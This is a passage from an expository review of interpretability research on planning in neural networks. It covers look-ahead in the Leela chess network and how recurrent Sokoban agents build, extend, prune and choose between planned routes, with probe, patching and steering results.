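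Cruz then patched one square at a time. Disrupting the first-move square of one line consistently made Leela more likely to choose the other line, and disrupting the third-move square often did too. For example, if the two lines are a bishop manoeuvre and a rook manoeuvre, disrupting the activations on the square where the rook would land two turns later tends to make Leela more likely to start with the bishop.

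So Leela represents two possible futures in the same forward pass, and each supports its own first move. This meets a modest standard for search, because the choice of move depends on two rival lines. But the network may compare them only in the final step, when it turns its scores into probabilities that must add up to one. Anything that lowers the score of the rook move then automatically raises the probability of the bishop move. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information within each line, with little exchange between them. This fits two independent calculations that meet only at the output, but it also fits two stored patterns that each favor a move. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that Leela considers only one line, but it gives little evidence about whether Leela works out the lines or recognizes them. The samples are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in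 each of the four types in the detailed results.

Jenner described a related test to Filan that avoids the problem with probabilities because it measures Leela's evaluation of the position. The test uses puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a checkmate sequence. When the researchers disrupted one of the moves, the evaluation stayed high. When they disrupted both, it dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A search would behave this way, since a position is as good as its best available line. The researchers tried the test only on a few puzzles they had set up themselves, and they never published it because they had no good way to find many more such puzzles.

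Cruz also built some positions by hand in which two different first moves each lead to mate in two. None of the four million Lichess puzzles had this feature, so it was probably rare in training. Leela sometimes played neither mate, even in fairly simple cases, whereas a program that reliably searched three moves deep would have found one. Whatever comparison Leela makes, it is less dependable than an explicit search in unfamiliar positions.

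### Solutions that the network finds and loses

A wrong move does not always mean that look-ahead was missing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined which move Leela gives the highest probability after each layer. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all later layers and uses the network's usual output stage to convert the activations into move probabilities.

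The provisional choices are sensible chess moves, and they improve with depth. In a tournament, playing the choice after layer 10 earned a rating of 1,082 and playing the one after the second-to-last layer earned 1,670, while the complete network reached 2,268. But through the middle layers, Leela's ranking of the possible moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking, so the choices do not settle gradually on the final answer.

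In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first after an earlier layer but not at the output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. In one forgotten puzzle, the correct move is a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. Leela gives it a probability of 61.5% after layer 12 but only 28.7% at the output, where a different queen capture, which loses, leads with 63.7%.

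The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, Leela instead plays a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and got similar results. A probe located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than nearly all patches on random squares. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 from the third move to the first also had an outsized effect.

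Still, the evidence doesn't show that look-ahead solves all 8,648 puzzles and something else then overrules it. A correct move may rank first at one of the 15 layers simply because it is a capture or a check, which earlier layers tend to favour. More than three quarters of the solutions are captures, and a similar share give check. A stricter analysis took the 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut all the head's other connections. The share that depends on look-ahead is probably higher, because information can travel by other routes, but the experiment demonstrates this dependence only for a minority.

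### Why look-ahead does not settle the move

Look-ahead is only one of many components that influence Leela's final score for a move. In one forgotten mate in two, Leela gives the correct move a 5.8% probability, and cutting the L12H12 connection lowers that to 1.0%. The connection therefore multiplied the odds of the correct move by about six, but the rest of the network counted so heavily against the move that it still came nowhere near first place.

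Sandmann and his co-authors think that much of this opposition comes from a learned preference for safe play. To measure this preference, they used handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as each king's safety and each side's threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change these scores. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

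They then steered the network. Using positions from ordinary games, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases Leela's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted every square's activations the opposite way just before the last layer. With this single change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

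This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it does not prove that steering uncovers solutions that look-ahead had already found. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that Leela had not solved at any layer. Part of the benefit must come from generally bolder play, which helps on puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice. The researchers also have no detailed account of how the network implements caution.

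This fault can survive training because giving up a queen is usually a mistake, so a network that learns to rate such moves low will do better on average. The last layer as a whole also makes Leela far stronger. To check whether the training target itself might discourage the solutions, the researchers ran the search that generates those targets on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution. These positions most likely never came up in training, and a rule that works in common positions carried over to rare ones where it fails.

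### What the winning chances can show

Sandmann and his co-authors also report that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's evaluation favours the correct move over the one it plays. They measured this by playing each of the two moves on the board and running the network again on the resulting positions. By then the sacrifice has already happened, and the win is one move closer and much easier to recognize. The test on composed problems used the evaluation of the starting position, before any move, so the 97.0% figure doesn't show that the network evaluated the starting position as winning and still chose the wrong move.

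The researchers measured that as well:

| Puzzles | Average winning chance at the starting position | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

At the start of a forgotten puzzle, Leela rates a loss as more likely than a win, which is consistent with its poor choice of move. The 97.0% figure explains why external search can correct that choice, since the search tries the sacrifice and gets a good evaluation back. The figure does not show that Leela recognized the win in the forward pass that chose the wrong move.

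The gap between 21.6% and 63.0% is much wider than the gap between 30% and 40% on the composed problems. This favours Jenner's reply, because on puzzles that Leela handles well, its evaluation does rise when it finds the move. But the two comparisons are not quite alike, because forgotten puzzles are a special kind of failure and the solved puzzles were filtered.

Using these numbers to detect look-ahead raises another difficulty. On average, Leela's estimate of its winning chance in a position is close to the mean of its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the probability of playing that move. For forgotten puzzles, the weighted mean is 23.0% and the direct estimate is 21.6%. The two can differ much more in a single puzzle, as in the queen sacrifice above, where the weighted mean is about 29% and the direct estimate is 12.3%.

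Suppose that Leela gives the only winning move in a composed problem a probability of 40% and evaluates the position after it as a certain win, while every other move loses. The same calculation gives a winning chance of 40%, which is about what the reader found. So a moderate estimate doesn't prove that Leela chose the move without regard to where it leads. By the same reasoning, the 63.0% on solved puzzles may largely reflect the probability Leela gives its first move, and a network that had memorized the right patterns could give that move just as high a probability.

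## A Sokoban network that forms plans and improves them with time

Leela learned from search results and chooses each move in one forward pass, so researchers have little opportunity to watch a plan develop. The networks studied in the puzzle game Sokoban learned from reward alone and carry activations over from one move to the next. Researchers can therefore follow a plan as it forms and test whether it improves with more time.

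In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. If it steps onto a square with a box, it pushes the box one square further, provided nothing is in the way. It cannot pull a box or push two at once.

Some pushes are irreversible. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the agent can no longer solve the level. Other mistakes are harder to see. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may block the only corridor to a box that the agent will not need to reach until many moves later. The reward scheme encourages this mistake in the short run, because the agent gets 1 point immediately for each box it puts on a target but gets 10 points only when it finishes the level.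 Sokoban has become a common test of planning because rules based only on the current position often miss such traps. Memorizing solutions also helps little, because a program generates new levels at random.

### A network that runs several times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that the later studies examine. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square. To update a square's activations, a layer combines its earlier activations on that square and the eight around it with the output of the layer below and an encoded picture of the board. The layer uses the same weights for every square.

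The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network makes nine successive updates before it moves. Its memory carries over after the move, so it can continue from its earlier computation.

The network's design contains no planning procedure, but it suits the puzzle because it stores information about each square separately and passes information between neighbouring squares.

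### What behaviour could not settle

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner just because of how it works inside. They proposed that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more time to compute.

The DRC passed all three tests. It solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for the best conventional network. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick. To test the effect of time, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network extra ticks on an unchanged board. This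 improved its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

We would expect these results from a planner, but other mechanisms could also produce them. For example, a network might use extra ticks to refine heuristic judgements about which squares are dangerous, without representing a route. The conventional network's 96% also shows that a high success rate does not require repeated ticks. Deciding between these explanations required looking at the activations.

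### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and studied it by probing, tracking and intervention, in that order. They guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan as labels on squares. They therefore defined two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto a square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next enter.
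- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off a square again and, if so, in which direction the next box will leave.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up onto a target. The box's starting square and the next one get the label "right", and the square where it turns gets "up". The researchers can assign these labels only after the agent has finished the level, so a probe that reads them earlier is predicting the agent's behaviour.

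Each of the main probes had only 160 parameters and read the 32 memory activations for one square in one layer. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw contents of the square. They also tried larger probes that read a 3 × 3 block of squares.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For a single label, F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct and *R* is the share of squares with that label that the probe identifies. Macro F1 averages this over the five labels, so rare directions count as much as "never". The ranges below cover the three layers.

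| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw puzzle | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's memory | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw puzzle | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the network's memory | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because knowing that a square is empty doesn't help much in predicting what will cross it. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. Reading more of the memory helps only a little, so the network seems to store most of the information about a square's future at that square.

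Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes, but did not do much better than probes trained on the raw puzzle. The plan is therefore more like a map covered in arrows than a list of instructions. The map shows where each box will go, but not which box the agent will push first.

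Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar map in a separately trained DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters, just over 1% as many as Leela. They adapted the probes from Bush and colleagues but tested them on hard levels, which an earlier DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. Their box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary level takes only 30 steps. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

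A network does not need ticks or memory to form the map. The same kind of probe reached an F1 of 84.5% on medium-difficulty levels when applied to a conventional network that computes everything afresh at each move. Unlike that network, the DRC can keep refining its map.

### Watching plans change

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after successive ticks and moves, on levels they had designed to show how it forms. Chains of arrows, often several at once, grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both the start and the goal.

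Some plans changed in ways that look like the result of evaluation. In one level, the decoded plan at first sent a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it or reached another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and by the fourth tick the plan sent the other box elsewhere.

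These are a few examples of each pattern from handmade levels, and the researchers did not count how often such repairs occur. The decoded maps also contain errors, mostly in the agent's path between pushes, though these usually disappear in later ticks.

The improvement over time has broader support. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The maps decoded from all three layers became better predictions of what the agent and the boxes would eventually do. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network and measured the effect on performance. With six such thinking steps, the network solved 6.9% of medium-difficulty levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. In the levels it solved only with extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about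 four steps too early.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether harder look-ahead takes longer. They built levels in which the agent starts beside a box at the entrance to a corridor, with a target on the entrance square and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, and counted the thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of them:

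| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backward from the far end. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed from sealing the corridor to moving the first box aside.

Distance across the board does not easily explain the delay. In each of the nine updates before a move, information can travel one square in any direction, including diagonally, so it could cross an 8 × 8 board before the agent first acts. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on the board. The extra time suggests that the network traces the corridor's path instead of only detecting a box at the end.

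### Pacing to gain time

In ordinary play, when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a small penalty, so circling lowers the total reward unless it helps later. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and explain it as a way for the network to get more ticks before it makes an irreversible push.

They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared the plans decoded when a cycle began with those decoded at the same step in other episodes. The plans at the start of a cycle were worse, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68%, but then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60.

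If the agent paces in cycles to gain time to think, standing still should work equally well. Making the network think for six steps at the start of a level, before the agent could move, removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also held the agent still just before it began a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves that it would have made after the cycle, for 30 steps or more.

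To test whether training rewards the delay, the researchers trained new networks that could choose to stand still. The penalty was 0.1 points for a move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still, depending on the network. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did so, while the total number of steps spent pacing or waiting stayed roughly constant. Training had evidently favoured the delay itself, and the networks stood still instead of pacing when the penalty for doing so was smaller.

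Taufeeque and colleagues describe most cycles as deliberate, which somewhat overstates the evidence. A probe for whether the agent was pacing reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The network may have learned to delay in certain kinds of position without representing that its plan is unfinished.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the decoded plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent could take either route to the area with the boxes. In others, it could push one box to a target by either route. They made 25 levels of each type and produced 200 by rotating and reflecting them. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

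The researchers then steered the network with the patterns from their probes, adding the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. The table shows average success rates for five sets of probe patterns and five sets of random patterns of similar size.

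| Layer altered | Agent route: probe patterns | Agent route: random patterns | Box route: probe patterns | Box route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random patterns almost never worked there. For agent routes, random patterns succeeded about 30% of the time on average, with very large differences between sets. Almost any disturbance on the short path may sometimes divert the agent. When the researchers left out the "never" patterns and used only the direction pattern, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes.

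The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, but the plans they decoded four steps later often showed the rest of it. The network had built a new plan around the marked square. They also used the method to improve play on 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without thinking time. Adding a pattern for entering the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, an effect that damage to the network alone would be unlikely to have.

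Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 situations from hard levels. They tried to change the direction of a move by editing the activations on the current square, using a more precise method than simple addition. Editing the box plan succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. For the agent's path, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. The box plan seems to come first, and the agent's path seems to matter mainly when the boxes leave the agent a choice, as in the levels that Bush and colleagues designed. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

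### When the plans appear in training

If the network uses its map to benefit from extra time, the map and the benefit should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with more readable maps gained more from the extra time. This correlation supports the link, but many abilities improve early in training, so it does not show that one caused the other.

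Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) found that the benefit from extra time emerges quickly during training and then slowly fades on easier levels. Their paper, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, is an earlier, behavioural version of the Taufeeque study. The later version reports that most of the gain appears within 70 million steps and persists on hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network gets better at taking the time it needs without being forced to.

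### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Interventions support the claim that the network forms plans and acts on them, because altering a square changes both the plan and what the agent does. The remaining condition in Bush and colleagues' definition is evaluation. The evidence for it comes mainly from inspected examples, including some in which the researchers added a wall partway through a level and the plan changed to avoid it. The corridor test also measures how long the network takes to avoid a bad push, but it does not show how the network identifies the push as bad.

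Taufeeque and colleagues looked more directly for evaluation, because a program that searches by comparing complete plans needs some estimate of how good each one is. Using probes, they could read the network's estimate for the whole position almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for rival plans and no sign that the network holds several plans at once. The number of thinking steps a level required also had little relation to the number of positions a standard search program examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this way. It may instead keep one plan and repair its faults, which could still satisfy the looser definition that Bush and colleagues use.

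The repairs sometimes fail. In one level, the network pushed a box onto a target, removed it to make room for a second box, then removed the second to make room for the first, and repeated this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether teams of AI agents could rediscover these results. They gave the teams a trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best on the probe results, did less well on the interventions and on how plans develop, and missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provided stronger support for that finding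 by identifying patterns in the weights that extend routes in both directions and cut back routes that run into obstacles.

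## How the Sokoban network builds and revises a plan

Probes can find a plan in the Sokoban network's activations and track its changes, but they cannot show which calculations change it. Those calculations depend on the network's weights, which are the same on every level. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a DRC(3,3) network already studied with probes. They describe how the network starts a route, extends it, abandons it at a wall and chooses between competing routes.

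### Path channels

The network's memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. Each channel is a grid with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that most mark future movements. They call these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right when one is there.

| Type of channel | Number | What it marks |
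|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined | 29 | Future movements in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate move |
| Board contents | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes also boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

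The first three types make up the 59 path channels.

To check their labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from a weighted sum of 17 features. Five features described the present board, and 12 described where the boxes and the agent would later go. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true activations. With only the five present-board features, the correlation fell to 0.21. These channels therefore contain information about the future that those five features do not provide.

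Most directions have several channels, partly because the network uses short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for steps 10 to 50. The separation matters when boxes must leave the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will soon push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term channel marks the square "right", while a long-term channel stores "down". The "right" mark keeps "down" out of the short-term channels until the agent has made the first push. Then the mark disappears, and the network copies "down" from the long-term channel to a short-term one.

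### How a route grows

A layer applies the same 3 × 3 blocks of weights, called kernels, to each square and its eight neighbours. A kernel that extends a route by one square can therefore do so anywhere on the board.

The first marks come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. In most "box right" channels, the encoder's weights activate squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target, where a route to the right is likely to begin and end. The other directions work the same way.

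Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive on the next, so one linear kernel marks the next square "right" as well. Another works backward from the target. A box must reach a square before it can move right from it, so this kernel also marks the previous square. These kernels produce the chains that Bush and colleagues saw growing from both ends in their decoded maps.

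Turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a route running right can continue downward. They have smaller weights than the linear kernels, so a route tends to continue straight and turns mainly when it can go no further.

With only these kernels, routes would run past targets and through walls. Negative contributions from the encoder and the board-contents channels normally stop them. If a route does run into an obstacle, the activation there can become negative. A simplified version of the network's update rule shows how:

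*h* ≈ *o* · tanh(*μ* + *i* · *j*)

Here *h* is the new activation on a square. The layer computes *i*, *j* and *o* from the square and its surroundings, and *μ* is an average that replaces an older part of the memory. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. On open floor, *i* and *o* both help to extend the route. On a wall, *o* becomes strongly negative, so a route that arrives there produces a negative *h*. Replacing the older part of the memory with its average lowered the network's performance by about 21%, while doing the same to *i*, *j* or *o* left the network unable to solve any level.

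The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so a negative value at the end of a route travels back along the route and erases the marks that led there. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to backtracking, in which a search program reaches a dead end, returns to an earlier junction and tries another way.

A simpler network studied at the start of this research also used negative values to rule out paths. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how it solves mazes that have no loops. Negative values spread from the dead ends, and a junction becomes positive if any positive value reaches it and negative if only negative values do.

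Finally, the network has to choose when several routes lead away from a square. The short-term box channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest direction weakens the others. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels do not take part, so they can store a later push without interfering with the next one.

### A box with two routes

An invented level shows how these steps fit together. A box starts in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 block with a wall in the middle, and its target is in the bottom right corner. The squares above and to the left of the block are floor, so the agent can get behind the box to push it right or down.

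| Box | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | Wall | **D** |
| **E** | **F** | Target |

The agent can push the box through A, B and D or through C, E and F, and both routes take four pushes. In the second version of the level, another wall fills square E, leaving only the upper route, through A, B and D.

Routes in the table grow by one square per tick, though the real network updates three layers in each tick and can extend routes faster. Another assumption in the table is that "down" starts slightly stronger than "right" on the box's square.

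| Tick | Both routes open | Wall on E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The box's square gets the marks "right" and "down". Beside the target, D gets "down" and F gets "right". | The same marks appear. |
| 2 | The marks spread from the box to A and C, and from the target to B and E. Both routes are now complete. | The marks spread to A, B and C, which completes the upper route. The chain growing back from F runs into the wall on E, where the "right" activation becomes negative. |
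| 3 | On the box's square, "down" begins to suppress "right". | The same happens on the box's square. The chain growing down from C also reaches the wall, and the "down" activation there becomes negative. The mark on F disappears. |
| 4 | "Right" disappears from the box's square. | "Right" is weak on the box's square, but the negative value from E erases the mark on C. |
| 5 | The marks on the upper route fade. | The negative value reaches the box's square and weakens "down". |
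| 6 | Only the lower route remains. | "Right" recovers, because "down" no longer suppresses it and the upper route still supports it. |

A small initial difference is enough to settle the choice in the open level. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that each update doubles each value and subtracts the other's old value. The values become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32. After the third update, "down" is above 1 and "right" is below 0.

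The researchers tested this mechanism on a level where a box had two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one, which began by going down, eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network could no longer choose between them. This is good evidence that the network uses the connections between directions to choose a route, although it comes from a level built for the test.

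### Does a wall really prune the route?

To test pruning, Taufeeque and colleagues used a larger level in which the natural route leads to a dead end. A chain growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. It turned at one wall and then ran into another. A negative value appeared there and travelled back to the junction, where the preferred direction weakened and the alternative replaced it. The network found the correct route by the ninth step. On a 40 × 40 version of the level, the marks faded before the route was complete.

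The researchers then ran the level again but forced the activations on the wall near the dead end to be positive. The network didn't backtrack, and its planned route went through the wall.

They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where a mark had lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after a neighbouring square in the same channel had become negative. Changing the negative value to a positive one of the same size prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

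The first figure strongly supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers attribute the second, lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They selected cases where a negative neighbour was already present, so neither figure measures the share of the network's plan changes that comes from pruning.

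### From the route to the next move

The network works out where the agent should go from the routes it has planned for the boxes. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the network copies marks from the "box down" channels to an "agent down" channel, moving them up one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the place where it has to start pushing. This explains why probe studies found that the plan for the boxes comes first and has more influence than the plan for the agent's path.

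The next-action channels then pick out the mark on the agent's current square. Four of these channels, one for each direction, locate the move. Another four spread the result across the whole grid, where the network's final layers use it. After the move, the new picture of the board activates encoder weights that erase the mark the agent has just used, leaving the rest of the plan for the next step.

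### Removing and editing the plan

If the path channels store the plan, the network should do badly when those channels cannot retain information from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the contents of selected channels with values computed in a single step, which removed anything accumulated over earlier steps.

| Channels affected | Fall in solve rate on medium-difficulty levels |
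|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 is the fairest, since disturbing more channels would probably do more damage whatever they contained. The path channels hold most of the memory that the network relies on. Other channels may still be important, such as the next-action channels. Disturbing those probably does little damage in this test because the network can recompute the immediate move at every step.

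The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different, randomly chosen action. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases. Editing each type alone allows a comparison with the earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which changed the network's plans using patterns learned by probes.

| Part of the plan | Success when editing channels directly | Best-case success when using probes |
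|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The difference for boxes is small enough to be due to chance. For the agent's path, editing the channels worked more than twice as often. Comparing best-case figures also favours the probes, because their average success rates were much lower.

Direct edits probably work better because a probe is trained only to predict a movement and can miss some of its causes. A probe may rely on activations that accompany the plan without influencing the agent. It may also ignore channels that duplicate information in others, because they add little to its accuracy. The training method for these probes encouraged this with a penalty on weight size that favours using few activations. An edit based on such a probe can leave some channels marking the old path, and the extension kernels can then rebuild the path from them.

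The probe for the agent's path had an F1 of 72.3%, so it predicted the path fairly well even though edits based on it rarely worked. Researchers often warn that probes can find information the network does not use. The failed edits here could lead to the opposite mistake, because they made the agent's path seem less influential than it is. A probe-based edit can fail even when the information matters, because the probe may have captured too little of it.

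The linear and turn patterns are clearest when averaged over many kernels. Among the individual kernels that connect one "box down" channel to another, many show the expected pattern but most do not. The argument therefore depends heavily on the experiments on pruning and on choosing between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues also analysed the weights of only one network. They are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by reward alone learns the same algorithm, because separately trained ones perform similarly and also benefit from extra time, but they cannot prove it. Networks with other designs, or trained on other games, may learn something different.

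### Which parts of a planner are present?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search program needs. The Sokoban network has a counterpart to each, though some match only loosely.

| Component | In a standard search program | In the Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Records each position that the program considers | Marks future movements on a map of the present board |
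| Transition model | Computes the position that follows each action | Extension kernels encode how an action moves a box or the agent by one square |
| Rule for what to explore next | Chooses the most promising position to extend | Many routes grow at once, and the relative size of the weights favours going straight |
| Value function | Scores the results so that the program can choose a plan | Stronger marks suppress weaker ones |

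The network's transition model is partial. A full model of Sokoban would take a board and an action and produce the complete next board. The kernels encode only the local rule that something pushed right ends up one square to the right. Other weights add the constraint that it cannot enter a wall. Much of this knowledge takes the form of a tendency to extend routes in legal ways, which the network can use without simulating a sequence of complete boards.

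The network's exploration rule is even less like a textbook planner's. A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, keeps a list of positions and estimates which one to explore next. The Sokoban network extends all its route fragments with the same kernels and has a fixed bias toward straight lines. These differences may explain why the earlier probe study found little relation between the thinking time a level required and the number of positions A* examined.

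The value function is the loosest match. The marks that represent a route also serve as its score, because connected marks strengthen one another and obstacles weaken them. In their conference presentation *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call this "sort of a value function". They still describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

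The experiment with two equally good routes also weakens the earlier probe study's tentative conclusion that the network does not search. The network briefly represents both routes and keeps the one with stronger activations, which is search in the modest sense of comparing alternatives. A probe for a separate value for each plan could easily miss this, because the score is spread across the activations that represent the route.

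The experiment shows only a local comparison, in which two directions compete on the square where a box's routes divide. It does not show that the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes, which a search program might need to do when the best route for one box gets in the way of another.

### Why short routes usually win

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of the marks does not include a penalty for each square in a route, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training and so had a reason to prefer short solutions.

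The researchers used a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The shorter route normally has an advantage because it needs fewer updates to connect the box to the target. They removed this advantage by writing both routes into the network's memory in advance, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, whose marks were stronger when they reached the target because that route approached it in a straight line.

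They then changed the gaps so that the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two. This time the shorter route won. Its total length was the same in both cases, so the outcome must have depended on how the last few squares filled in.

The network therefore usually finds short routes because they connect first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removes the others. If it stored a penalty for every step, it should not have chosen the 13-square route in the first test, since the six extra pushes lose 0.6 points. In normal play the two methods mostly lead to the same choice, so training put little pressure on the network to calculate length separately.

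This result comes from one level and from memory contents that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show how often the network takes a needlessly long route in practice. It also applies only to the choice between routes. The network has a separate output that estimates its future reward, which may well take route length into account. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this output counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not show that it does.

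### What the researchers could not explain

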